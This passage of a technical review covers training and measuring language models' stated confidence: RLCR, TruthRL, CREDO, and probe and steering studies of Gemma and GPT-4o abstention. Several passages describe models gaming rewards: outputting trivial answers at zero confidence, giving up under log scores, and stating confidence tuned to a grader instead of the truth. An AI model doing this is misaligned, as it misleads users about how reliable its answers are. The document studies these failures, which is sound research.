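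It isn't obvious that this encourages good answers. A model could avoid the penalty by writing something certainly wrong and reporting 0%. Suppose the answer has probability $p$ of being right. The expected Brier penalty is $(q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$, as in the first section, so the expected reward is

$$p - (q-p)^2 - p(1-p) = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

For any given answer, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence $q$ equals the probability $p$ that the answer is right, which earns $p^2$. At $p = 0.6$, reporting 60% earns 0.36 on average, while reporting 100% earns 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.20. Because $p^2$ grows with $p$, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. An answer that is certain to be wrong earns nothing when reported with zero confidence.

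The reward must give correctness enough weight. If a right answer earned only half a point before the penalty, honest reporting would earn $p^2 - p/2$ on average. That is negative whenever $p$ is below one half, so the model would do better to write nonsense and report 0% confidence. When Damani and colleagues took a model they had already trained for accuracy and continued training it without the correctness term, it began to output empty or trivial answers with zero confidence. Its accuracy fell to zero and its calibration became perfect.

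This reward is exactly twice the score from the theory section for a model that faces every confidence target from 0 to 1 and answers whenever the target is below $q$. RLCR therefore trains this behaviour for all targets at once, while benchmark designers would otherwise have to test it one target at a time.

### Why the log score fails

The Brier score is not the only proper scoring rule. The log score charges $-\ln q$ when the answer is right and $-\ln(1-q)$ when it is wrong, and it also has its best expected value at $q = p$. Combined with the correctness reward, it gives an honest model

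$$p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

| Chance of being right | Honest reward, Brier score | Honest reward, log score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.09 | −0.31 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 60% | 0.36 | −0.07 |
| 80% | 0.64 | +0.30 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When the reward combines correctness with a log score for confidence, an answer that is certain to be wrong, given with zero confidence, earns more reward on average than an honest attempt at any question the model has less than about a 65% chance of getting right. Giving correctness more weight shrinks this range but never removes it, because the expected log penalty for an honest report rises too steeply as the chance of being right increases from zero. The expected Brier penalty is at most 0.25 and rises slowly enough near zero for the correctness reward to outweigh it.

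Damani and colleagues compared the log and Brier scores in a guessing game. The model saw up to five draws from a hidden distribution over five options and had to predict the next one, or it could give an invalid answer with zero confidence. The model trained with the log score learned to give the invalid answer almost every time, for an accuracy of 0 and an ECE of 0. The one trained with the Brier score was right 34.4% of the time, with an ECE of 0.02. On HotpotQA, however, the model trained with the log score answered 59.5% of questions correctly and had an ECE of 0.07, only slightly worse than with the Brier score. The log score's incentive to give up affects a model only if the model finds that strategy during training.

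### What RLCR changed

For the main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs. In the original data, two paragraphs hold the evidence for each question. The researchers kept both for a third of the questions, removed one for another third, and removed both for the rest. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and a confidence between 0 and 1. It responded to each question 32 times, and training reinforced the responses that scored above the average for that question.

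The in-domain test used 1,000 new questions with all the evidence present. The other tasks were two sets of questions on trivia, two on mathematics, one on common sense and one on graduate-level science.

| Method | HotpotQA: accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Other tasks: accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Correctness only, stated confidence | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
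| Correctness only, answer probability | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 53.9% | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Correctness only, separate judge model | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| RLCR, stated confidence | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

RLCR reduced ECE from 0.37 with correctness-only training to 0.03 on HotpotQA, and from 0.46 to 0.21 on the other tasks, with almost no loss of accuracy. An ECE of 0.21 is still large, since it means that stated confidence differed from actual accuracy by 21 percentage points on average.

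Most of the improvement came from the reward, not the instruction to reflect. When the correctness-only model had to write the same kind of analysis before stating its confidence, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 even when it skipped the analysis.

RLCR lowered the Brier score on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.21, but a model could get much of that gain by learning only its average accuracy. A model that stated 62% for every answer would have scored about 0.24. The RLCR model learned more than its average accuracy, since its confidence varied widely between questions and separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well.

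The ability to separate right answers from wrong ones has not been reproduced as reliably as the lower ECE. With the same training, OLMo-2-7B and Qwen3-8B reached an AUROC of only 0.58 on HotpotQA. Lee and Lee used RLCR to train the same Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA. Their model had a good in-domain ECE of 0.07, but its AUROC was 0.57 both in-domain and on other tasks. Their set-up and test sets differ in places, so this is not an exact replication, but it suggests that the AUROC of 0.69 is towards the favourable end of the range.

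Damani and colleagues also checked whether the models' stated confidences were consistent with each other, which doesn't require an answer key. If only one answer to a question can be right, the confidences a model gives to different answers shouldn't add up to more than 100%. They sampled several answers to each question and added up the average confidence for each distinct answer. The RLCR model's totals clustered around 100% on HotpotQA. On other tasks they often exceeded 100%, though by less than the correctness-only model's totals did. The RLCR model could therefore be quite confident in two contradictory answers on unfamiliar material.

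### Stated confidence and answer probability

On HotpotQA, RLCR's stated confidence has an AUROC of 0.69. Answer probability has an AUROC of 0.72, but this measures how well the correctness-only model's token probabilities rank that model's own answers. Because the RLCR model is a different network with different answers, the comparison doesn't show that it has a better signal than the confidence it states. The difference could also be chance, since with 1,000 test questions each AUROC is uncertain by about three points.

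The comparison does show that a useful ranking on HotpotQA didn't require the calibration reward. The model trained only for correctness already had one, and a developer could have fixed its poor calibration by rescaling. On other tasks the order reverses, with stated confidence scoring 0.68 and answer probability 0.60. After training on mathematics, stated confidence also scores higher in-domain, at 0.67 compared with 0.52.

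None of this shows whether an RLCR-trained model's stated confidence follows its internal signal, because two scores can have the same AUROC but rank the questions differently. A test would have to compare stated confidence with answer probability, or with a probe's output, question by question in the same trained model.

The separate judge model read the question and the correctness-only model's written solution, without access to that model's activations. It reached an AUROC of 0.66 on HotpotQA and 0.78 on mathematics, the latter well above RLCR's 0.67. Much of a trained model's stated confidence could therefore come from what any reader could see in its solution. RLCR's clearest advantage is on unfamiliar tasks, where the judge's AUROC was only 0.58. Damani and colleagues suggest three possible explanations. A model that both solves the problem and rates the answer may reuse the internal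 representations it built while solving, reasoning about uncertainty may help, and the confidence may have to keep adapting as the model improves during training. The first would favour the tracking explanation, but the experiment doesn't separate the three.

### RL-ARC and confidence in the reasoning

Lee and Lee have the model state its confidence $r$ that its reasoning is sound, in addition to its confidence $c$ in the answer. Their method, RL-ARC, starts from the RLCR reward and subtracts $\lambda_1(c-r)^2$ when the answer is right and $\lambda_2 r^2$ when it is wrong. These penalties are meant to discourage high confidence in an answer that rests on doubtful reasoning.

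After training on mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B had an ECE of 0.16 on other tasks with RL-ARC and 0.20 with RLCR, and its accuracy was about a point higher. Its AUROC was 0.54 with both. Qwen3-8B improved a little on both measures, as its ECE fell from 0.22 to 0.17 and its AUROC rose from 0.66 to 0.69.

The formula suggests one reason why ECE improves more than AUROC. Suppose both weights equal $\lambda$ and the model chooses $r$ to maximize its reward. The best confidence to state is then

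$$c = \frac{p}{1 + \lambda p(1-p)}$$

which is always below $p$ unless the answer is certainly right or certainly wrong. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and a 60% chance of being right, the best report is about 54%. The RL-ARC reward is therefore no longer proper: it pays the model to understate its confidence. That helps on unfamiliar tasks, where models are still overconfident, but a general downward shift does nothing to separate right answers from wrong ones. The ablations are consistent with this. The penalty on wrong answers alone brought ECE on other tasks down to 0.15, while the term for right answers alone left it at 0.21.

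### Reading the number from token probabilities

Fan and colleagues argue that the problem is having the model write its confidence as text. They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics and code with several methods, including RLCR, and found that the stated numbers clustered on a few values. They measured variety as the number of equally common values that would be just as diverse, and this stayed in single digits for every trained model. The untrained model had the same problem. In mathematics, a user setting a threshold on the RLCR model's confidence would have had only about 15 distinct settings to choose from.

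The histograms in the RLCR paper look quite different, with many answers given a confidence between 40% and 80% and some at either end. The two papers used different models and tasks, and Fan and colleagues ran RLCR as a competitor to their own method. Bunching is evidently a risk of written confidence, but its degree varies.

Writing a number also adds noise, because the model samples it. A model that says 50% half the time and 70% the other half, when 60% would be right, has an expected Brier score 0.01 worse than if it always said 60%. In their method, CREDO, the researchers reserve two tokens, one for high and one for low confidence, and read the probabilities that the model assigns to them at a fixed place after the answer:

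$$c = \frac{P(\text{high})}{P(\text{high}) + P(\text{low})}$$

This number varies smoothly with the model's weights, so training can compute how a small change to each weight would alter the squared error and adjust the weights directly. Training a written number requires trying different numbers and reinforcing those that score well. CREDO's target mixes whether this answer was right with the share of the model's eight attempts at the question that were right.

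In mathematics, 98.6% of the most confident half of CREDO's answers were right, compared with 95.2% for RLCR. In code, the figures were 88.5% and 80.9%. Part of this advantage arises because CREDO models answered more questions correctly overall.

Fan and colleagues also ran a side experiment that bears more directly on whether a model's stated confidence follows an internal signal. Without retraining the models, they replaced the confidence number each one wrote with the average of all the digits it might have written, weighted by their probabilities.

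| Model | Mathematics: AUROC of written number | AUROC of digit average | Code: AUROC of written number | AUROC of digit average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Correctness only | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| RLCR | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

In the untrained and correctness-only models, the digit probabilities held information that the written number lost, whereas the RLCR model's written number kept almost all the information in its digit probabilities. Yet the RLCR model's digit average ranked answers no better than the correctness-only model's. RLCR therefore seems mainly to have taught the model to express a signal it already had, as the tracking explanation predicts. The evidence is weak because each figure averages only three training runs, and the correctness-only models varied a lot between runs. The written number is also chosen directly from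 the digit probabilities, so they give little evidence about signals deeper in the network.

CREDO shows the user a quantity read from the model's computation, so the question of whether the model's words match its internal signal does not arise. Training still pushes that quantity towards the grade, so if the grades are wrong, the readout will be wrong in the same way.

*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani et al., 2026) extends RLCR to models that give several answers at once. In one example, a model reads a patient's symptoms and lists tuberculosis at 40% confidence, pneumonia at 30% and bronchitis at 30%. The reward is the number of correct answers listed, minus the average squared difference between each answer's confidence and its correctness (1 if right, 0 if wrong). On a medical dataset with several acceptable diagnoses per patient, the trained model gave 0.77 correct diagnoses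 per patient, compared with 0.65 from three separate attempts by a single-answer RLCR model. But its first diagnosis was right 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the single-answer model.

### Three-way rewards

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler reward that doesn't require the model to state a numerical confidence. The model gets +1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. An answer with probability $p$ of being right earns $2p - 1$ on average, so answering beats declining when $p$ is above 50%. This is the theory section's rule with a confidence target of 50%, applied as a training reward instead of stated in the prompt.

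The training compares several responses to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If wrong answers outnumber right ones, the average is below zero, so "I don't know", which scores zero, is better than average and the model becomes more likely to decline. If right answers outnumber wrong ones, declining becomes less likely. The abstention methods in the previous section fixed which questions the model should decline before training began, whereas here that depends on the model's success rate on each question and changes as it learns. With a two-way reward of +1 for right answers and −1 for everything else, declining scores the same as a wrong answer, and abstention soon disappeared.

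Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested it on CRAG and three other sets. The table shows the results when the model had no access to documents. $J$ again combines the share of errors withheld with the share of right answers kept, but here it uses the two-way model's answers instead of forced guesses.

| Test questions | Two-way reward: right / wrong | Three-way reward: right / wrong / declined | $J$ |
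|---|---|---|---|
| CRAG | 42.8 / 57.2 | 38.7 / 16.3 / 45.0 | 0.62 |
| Natural Questions | 47.4 / 52.6 | 43.8 / 30.9 / 25.3 | 0.34 |
| HotpotQA | 40.2 / 59.8 | 33.2 / 18.9 / 47.9 | 0.51 |
| MuSiQue | 16.4 / 83.6 | 8.2 / 16.0 / 75.8 | 0.31 |

On CRAG, training with the three-way reward avoided 41 errors per 100 questions and lost 4 right answers, a far better trade-off than most of the abstention training in the previous section. On new question sets, the model was clearly less selective about when to abstain, though still much better than abstaining at random.

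On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the model trained with the three-way reward declined only 2.7% of questions and got 84.6% right, slightly more than before training. Wei and colleagues also trained a model on CRAG by imitation, with "I don't know" as the target for questions it had failed in all 256 attempts. That model declined 91.3% of the GSM8K problems. The three-way reward evidently did not teach the model to decline whenever a question looked unfamiliar.

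They also varied the reward for declining, here for the version with access to documents.

| Reward for declining | Should answer when $p$ is above | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 |

Raising the reward for declining from 0 to 0.5 made the model decline about 10 more questions per 100 and give about 6 fewer right answers. It therefore had, on average, a roughly 63% chance of answering the newly declined questions correctly, within the 50% to 75% range that the payoffs imply. Models that only read about the payoffs in a prompt, as with I-CALM, responded less sensibly, but training on the payoffs required a separate model for each reward.

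Wei and colleagues conclude that 0 is the best reward for declining. Their main score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, which is what a reward of 0 trains the model to maximize. If the score gave half a point for each "I don't know", the model trained with +0.5 would score higher than the one trained with 0, by 51.6 to 49.2.

Training a model to decline does little to improve its stated confidence. Damani and colleagues trained a model with 1 point for a right answer, 0.5 for declining and 0 for a wrong answer, which has the same break-even point of 50%. When they then told it to answer every question and state its confidence, it had an AUROC of 0.61 and an ECE of 0.31 on HotpotQA. Its calibration was much closer to that of correctness-only training than to that of RLCR. Under a three-way reward, the best choice between answering and declining depends only on whether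 the chance of being right is above the threshold, so training doesn't reward the model for distinguishing a 55% chance from a 95% chance.

### Rewards that never measure the internal signal

RLCR, RL-ARC and the three-way rewards depend only on what the model writes and the answer key. Two models that write the same words in response to a question therefore earn the same reward, even if their internal computations differ.

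As with the threshold rule, an internal signal helps a model only as far as it predicts the grade better than the text does, and the gain is often slight. If the 80/40 model, which is right on 80% of capital cities and 40% of minor footballers, states 60% every time, it gets an average reward of 0.36 under RLCR. Stating 80% for capitals and 40% for footballers raises the average to (0.64 + 0.16)/2 = 0.40, and the model can do this with a memorized number for each topic just as well as with an internal signal that separates the two. If a finer signal also separates the 30 capitals that the model is sure of from the 20 on which it has an even chance, stating different confidences for the two groups raises the average for capitals from 0.64 to 0.70. In the HotpotQA training, the text itself showed when a paragraph was missing, which was a strong clue that the answer would be wrong.

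A model can be penalized heavily for faithfully reporting its internal confidence in a popular misconception. Suppose the internal signal indicates 95% confidence on a group of such questions, but only 20% of the answers are right. Reporting 95% earns 0.04 − 0.56 = −0.52 on average, while reporting 20% earns 0.04. Training therefore favours a model that recognizes such questions and states low confidence, even if its internal signal stays high. Users would be better off, but the stated confidence would be further from the internal signal.

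A model always earns the most by stating the probability that the grader will accept its answer. If the grader misses half of all errors, a model with a 60% chance of being right should therefore state 80%. Wei and colleagues found similar results when they scored TruthRL's answers with three different judge models, so the model probably didn't learn the quirks of one judge, though all three could miss the same errors. The HotpotQA grader in the RLCR experiment rejected correct answers that didn't exactly match the answer key, so the model learned to predict whether its wording would match as well as whether its answer was true.

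## Measurements inside models: what stated confidence reports

A reward based only on a model's words and an answer key cannot show where the model's stated confidence comes from. Researchers can learn more by measuring the model's activations as it answers, and by altering them to see whether its behaviour changes. Two 2026 Google DeepMind studies take this approach, one by Kumaran and colleagues in March and one by Kumaran alone in June. They find that stated confidence tracks something inside the model, but predicts what the model will do with an answer better than it predicts whether the answer is right.

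### Whether models use confidence to decide when to abstain

Kumaran and colleagues turned SimpleQA, a benchmark of hard factual questions, into a multiple-choice test with four options. One question asks who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, and offers the right name alongside Kazuo Tanaka, Linus Pauling and "Golden Gate". They gave 1,000 such questions to GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. The experiment had four phases:

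1. The model chose an answer and had no option to abstain. The researchers recorded its answer probability, rescaled with temperature scaling on 1,000 other questions. In a separate prompt, they showed the model its answer and asked for a confidence on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain".
2. The model saw the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain.
3. The researchers altered the activations of Gemma 3 as it chose among the five options.
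4. They told the models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a threshold, which they varied from 0% to 100%.

The table shows how the abstention option affected three of the models, per 100 questions. The values of $J$ (0 for random abstention, 1 for perfect) are calculated from the paper's figures, using first-phase answers in place of forced guesses.

| Model | Right when it had to answer | Right / wrong / declined with the option to abstain | $J$ |
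|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7 | 30.0 / 13.4 / 56.6 | 0.10 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7 | 13.8 / 4.2 / 82.0 | 0.07 |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8 | 40.1 / 16.1 / 43.8 | 0.14 |

All three models abstained often but not very selectively. GPT-4o gave up about 34 right answers to avoid 23 wrong ones. Multiple-choice questions make selective abstention harder, because some right answers are lucky guesses that no internal signal could identify. The prompt also warned that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one, and this warning may have caused some of the abstentions. Llama 3.1 70B abstained on only 4% of questions, and the researchers excluded it from the analysis.

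The abstentions depended on confidence. For GPT-4o, the researchers compared four predictors of abstention: the answer probability from the first phase, the question's difficulty (the share of 20 other GPT-4o runs that got it right), an embedding of the question's wording, and how closely text from Wikipedia matched the question. On a measure of fit where 0 means no predictive power, answer probability scored 0.106, difficulty 0.019, wording 0.017 and the Wikipedia match 0.005. A rise of 10 percentage points in answer probability lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 points.

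This is some evidence against the idea, which the grader explanation would suggest, that models decline by topic or apparent difficulty. It isn't conclusive, because the researchers reduced each embedding to ten numbers, which kept only 23% of the variation between questions, and a learned list of risky topics could depend on the discarded variation. A fit of 0.106 also leaves most of the variation in GPT-4o's abstentions unexplained.

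### Changing the signal and changing the threshold

Kumaran and colleagues used activation steering to test whether the signal causes abstention. In activation steering, researchers add a fixed pattern to a model's activations and observe how its output changes. The team chose 50 questions that Gemma 3 had answered correctly, 25 on which it was confident and 25 on which it was not. They subtracted the average activations of the second group from those of the first and used the difference as the pattern. They then added or subtracted this pattern at the last token before the answer on 500 other questions.

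Without steering, Gemma 3 abstained on 28.2% of questions. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0% (both averaged over layers 30 to 40). Accuracy on the attempted questions was 59.2% with the strongest low-confidence steering and 53.7% with the strongest high-confidence steering. If steering changed only whether the model answered, not which option it picked, the model was right on about 51% of the additional questions it attempted.

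The effect is large, but the choice of pattern makes it less informative than it looks. The researchers defined "confident" as a large margin between the probability of the best real option and the probability of the abstention option. The pattern therefore includes the model's inclination to abstain, and adding it would be expected to affect abstention. They also attribute 67% of the effect to a shift of probability from the abstention option to the real ones, and 26% to a change in the rule that turns confidence into a decision. But the model picks whichever option is most probable, so shifting probability away from abstention is nearly the same as abstaining less. The experiment shows more clearly that these activations control the decision than that they represent the chance of being right.

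The last phase tested the threshold. For GPT-4o, leaving aside a small term for difficulty, the threshold $T$ at which the model was equally likely to answer and abstain was

$$T = 1.80\,C - 97.6$$

where $C$ is its calibrated answer probability in percent. A model that followed the instruction exactly would have $T = C$. At 80% confidence, GPT-4o was already as likely to abstain as to answer when told to use a threshold of 46%. At the same confidence, the figure was 54% for Gemma 3 and 76% for DeepSeek, which came closest to following the rule.

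All the models therefore responded to the threshold, but most put the boundary between answering and abstaining in the wrong place. They still did better than models given announced payoffs in the studies described earlier, probably because a model given an explicit threshold doesn't have to work out how confident it needs to be. Abstention also depended heavily on the prompt's wording. Gemma 3 hardly abstained under the prompt that worked for GPT-4o, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and kept the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%.

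### Two confidence measures that only partly agree

Stated confidence and calibrated answer probability correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4. If both were accurate readings of one internal quantity, they would agree much more closely. Stated confidence was worse than answer probability at separating right answers from wrong ones, but in all four models it helped predict abstention even after the researchers controlled for answer probability.

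Kumaran and colleagues used a linear probe to look for the source of both measures in Gemma 3's activations at the last token before the answer. The activations explained 58% of the variation in answer probability and 39% of the variation in stated confidence. Answer probability could not account for 27 of those 39 percentage points. Stated confidence therefore has a basis in the model's computation, and part of that basis is present before the model answers or is asked how confident it is. At the last token of the question, before the options appear, the activations explained almost none of the variation in either measure, so stated confidence was evidently not just a response to the topic.

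The same activations carried little information about whether the answer was right. A probe trained to predict correctness had an AUROC of 0.59, about the same as Gemma 3's answer probability (0.62). The probe's output did not help to predict abstention once the researchers controlled for both confidence measures. So Gemma 3 did not seem to abstain based on internal information about its errors that the confidence measures missed.

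### The decision-truth gap

Stated confidence may follow an internal state that is only weakly related to correctness. Kumaran proposes that this state reflects the model's readiness to commit to its answer. To test this, he had models answer a question and then rate their confidence in a separate prompt. Neither prompt mentioned abstention. Later, he gave each model the question and its answer again and had it choose between sending the answer to an imaginary user and replying "I don't know".

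Each confidence measure can then serve as a predictor of two outcomes on the same questions. The decision-truth gap is the difference between how well it predicts them:

$$\Delta_{DT} = \text{AUROC}_{\text{abstention}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}$$

A positive gap means that the measure is a better guide to the decision than to correctness.

The study covered eight set-ups, four with written reasoning and four without, and Qwen 3 235B appears in both groups. The table shows SimpleQA results for the models without written reasoning, with confidence stated on the ten-step scale.

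| Model | Stated confidence: correctness | Abstention | Gap | Calibrated answer probability: correctness | Abstention | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.56 | 0.79 | +0.23 | 0.62 | 0.77 | +0.14 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.53 | 0.80 | +0.26 | 0.66 | 0.62 | −0.04 |
| GPT-4o | 0.59 | 0.71 | +0.12 | 0.74 | 0.84 | +0.10 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.56 | 0.65 | +0.10 | 0.73 | 0.67 | −0.06 |

Gemma 4's stated confidence was barely better than chance at identifying its right answers, but quite good at predicting which answers it would later withhold. Over 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and confidence format, stated confidence predicted withholding better than correctness by an average of 0.16. The same gap for calibrated answer probability was statistically indistinguishable from zero over 23 combinations. On SimpleQA, GPT-4o's gaps for the two measures were almost the same when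 it used a ten-step confidence scale, but its stated-confidence gap rose to 0.24 when it gave a number from 0 to 100.

Removing the warning that some questions might have no correct option reduced GPT-4o's abstention rate on the SimpleQA questions from 72% to 35%, but the gap for stated confidence remained positive for nearly every model and question set.

As before, the decisions were not very selective. Kumaran reports each model's abstention rate after wrong answers minus its rate after right ones, which is the same quantity as $J$. This difference ranged from 0.03 to 0.22 for the models without written reasoning and from 0.05 to 0.26 for those with it. A measure that predicts these decisions well may therefore not predict errors well.

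### Why a positive gap is not enough

Even a perfectly calibrated estimate of correctness can have a large decision-truth gap. If the 80/40 model answers whenever its confidence is above 50%, its stated confidence predicts its abstentions perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but predicts correctness with an AUROC of only 0.71. The gap of +0.29 is larger than any in the table, even though the model's reports are as honest as they could be. It arises because the model's confidence determines its decision, while the correctness of any single answer depends partly on chance.

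Kumaran tries to solve this problem by removing the part of stated confidence that reflects evidence about the answer. He uses calibrated answer probability as a stand-in for that evidence. For each model and question set, he fits a straight line that predicts stated confidence from answer probability, and keeps the residual, which is stated confidence minus the prediction. A positive residual means the model stated more confidence than the line predicted from its answer probability.

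He argues that if stated confidence were only a noisy reading of the evidence, the residual would predict nothing. If stated confidence also contained a separate readiness to commit, the residual would predict abstention but not correctness. Across the eight combinations of model and question set, the residual predicted abstention with a median AUROC of 0.64 and correctness with a median of 0.49, which is about chance. When he instead removed stated confidence from answer probability, what remained still predicted both correctness (median 0.69) and abstention (median 0.63).

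The effect varied widely between models. After the same adjustment, Gemma 4's stated confidence on SimpleQA kept about 90% of its above-chance power to predict abstention, while GPT-4o's kept 17%. Also controlling for the question's difficulty made almost no difference in either model, so the remaining part of stated confidence was not simply a judgement of how hard the question looked.

In several cases, the residual predicted correctness worse than chance, so answers with unexpectedly high stated confidence were more likely to be wrong. Part of this reversal is probably an artefact of the calculation, though Kumaran treats it as particularly strong evidence against the noisy-reading account. On MMLU-Pro, Gemma 4 stated a confidence of 100 for 98.6% of its answers. Subtracting a multiple of answer probability from a number that hardly changes leaves a residual that ranks the questions in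 the reverse order of answer probability. Answer probability had an AUROC of 0.80 for correctness there, so the expected AUROC for the residual is about 0.20, and the measured value was 0.215. A ten-step scale must produce a milder form of the same effect when many answers share the same step.

However, the conclusion that stated confidence adds little information about correctness does not depend on this calculation. When Kumaran used all the confidence measures together to predict correctness, answer probability alone accounted for 42% to 87% of what they explained. The stated measures typically contributed about 2% that answer probability did not. When predicting abstention, the more useful of the two stated measures uniquely contributed 16% to 64%.

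### Readiness to commit, or a mistaken estimate

It is less clear that the leftover part is a readiness to commit. Suppose a model estimates its chance of being right, but the estimate contains an error, perhaps because the model overrates familiar-looking answers. It states this estimate when asked for its confidence and also uses it to decide whether to abstain. If a researcher removes the part of the estimate that reflects good evidence, the error remains. The error doesn't predict correctness, but it does predict abstention because the model acted on it, which matches the pattern in the data.

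The prediction that noise would be unrelated to abstention holds only if the noise affects the stated number but not the decision to abstain. The residual analysis therefore rules out the possibility that the model estimates correctness accurately and only expresses the estimate imprecisely, but an inaccurate estimate could still govern both the stated confidence and the decision. Kumaran says that an estimate need not match the truth to count as confidence, and he does not claim that stated confidence is uninformative about correctness.

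The format of the experiment may also make stated confidence and abstention more closely related. Both prompts show the model the question and an answer labelled "Your previous answer", then ask it to judge that answer. The researcher measures answer probability earlier, while the model is still choosing its answer. If seeing an answer attributed to itself makes a model more or less critical, its stated confidence and its decision whether to abstain would shift in similar ways, but its answer probability would not be affected.

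Under either account, a high stated confidence is a better sign that the model will stand by its answer than that the answer is correct, so the difference matters little to users. It matters more for training, because feedback from an answer key could make a mistaken estimate more accurate. But if stated confidence expresses a separate readiness to commit to an answer, training might only lower that readiness on the kinds of question where committing has been penalized.

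### Answer probability in reasoning models

All of this depends on answer probability being a reasonable stand-in for the model's evidence. That is plausible for a model that must immediately reply with a single digit, but much less so for a reasoning model, which mostly copies out an answer it has already reached.

Kumaran tried to avoid this by interrupting the reasoning. On most of the multiple-choice questions, he cut it off at 95% of its length, asked for the current answer, and recorded the probabilities of the options. This was too early on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, because Gemini 3 Flash had often not yet reached an answer. The AUROC for correctness was about 0.52. He therefore recorded the probabilities after the reasoning had finished, which raised the AUROC to 0.58.

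The resulting measure was available for seven combinations of model and question set, and in four of them stated confidence predicted correctness better.

| Model | Questions | Stated confidence: AUROC for correctness | Answer probability: AUROC for correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | SimpleQA | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | MMLU-Pro | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | SuperGPQA | 0.63 | 0.58 |
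| Gemini 3 Flash | Humanity's Last Exam | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Qwen 3 235B | SimpleQA | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 3 235B | MMLU-Pro | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 3 235B | SuperGPQA | 0.64 | 0.56 |

The decision-truth gap for stated confidence was as large in reasoning models as in the others, with a median of +0.16, and was positive in 15 of 16 combinations. But the gap alone proves little, as the 80/40 model shows, and the residual analysis provides much weaker evidence here. After Kumaran removed the effects of answer probability and whether the answer was right, stated confidence typically kept 87% of its power to predict abstention. When answer probability is a poor guide to correctness, removing it leaves most of the model's evidence in place, so one would expect a high figure under either account.

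The case that stated confidence reflects something other than evidence is thus strongest for models that answer immediately. For reasoning models, stated confidence may be the best guide to correctness available to users, though its AUROC of 0.54 to 0.70 is modest.

### The later decision inside Gemma 4

Kumaran also looked in Gemma 4's activations for the readiness to commit. He read them at the token immediately after the model's answer, a position that earlier work on Gemma 3 had found to play a causal part in stated confidence. He then trained one linear probe to predict whether the answer was right and another to predict whether the model would later withhold it.

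| Probe predicts | AUROC at the end of the question | AUROC just after the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the answer is right | 0.53 | about 0.66 |
| Whether the model will later abstain | 0.68 | 0.94 |

The model's activations predicted very well whether it would abstain, even before it saw the prompt offering that choice. They outperformed stated confidence on both scales and answer probability combined by about 0.12. The probe's scores were nearly all-or-nothing, falling into two separate groups. The smaller group contained 15.7% of the questions, close to the 15.3% on which the model went on to abstain. Gemma 3 gave similar results, with 0.95 for predicting the decision and 0.64 for predicting correctness.

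The difference between 0.94 and 0.66 is not surprising. The model computes its later decision from much the same text, using the same weights and no random sampling, so a good probe should be able to predict it. Whether the answer is right depends on the world, and a probe cannot extract knowledge that the model doesn't have. The two probes' directions, meaning the patterns of activation to which each one responds, give stronger but still limited evidence that the probes read different signals. The directions were almost exactly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of −0.01, whereas two probes reading the same signal should have pointed along a common line. However, unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular, and noise in a weak correctness probe would push the similarity towards zero.

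A steering experiment provides more direct evidence. Kumaran averaged Gemma 4's activations on the 100 questions where its stated confidence was highest and subtracted the average for the 100 where it was lowest. He did the same for answer probability. The two resulting patterns overlapped, with a cosine similarity of 0.35 to 0.48 in the relevant layers, so he removed from each the part it shared with the other. He then added what remained to the model's activations as it decided whether to commit.

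Pushing the pattern specific to stated confidence towards low confidence made Gemma 4 abstain more often. Pushing it towards high confidence had a smaller effect, possibly because the model rarely abstained to begin with. The pattern specific to answer probability also changed the abstention rate. The pattern specific to stated confidence therefore affects Gemma 4's behaviour, even apart from answer probability. This design is more convincing than the March experiment because the pattern comes from answers the model gave before it had the option to abstain.

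The separation may not hold in other models. In Gemma 3, the two patterns had a cosine similarity of about 0.80, and Kumaran did not try to separate them because they were so close. The experiment also changed the decision to abstain, not the stated confidence. It supports a common cause for the two, but testing the tracking explanation would require altering the model's information about correctness and seeing whether its stated confidence changes accordingly.

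### Knowledge that models hold but do not express

The two studies found little information about correctness in the models' activations beyond what the outward measures already provided. In Gemma 4, the correctness probe did about as well as stated confidence and answer probability combined. Gekhman and colleagues, whose Volvo example appears in the first section, seem to reach the opposite conclusion.

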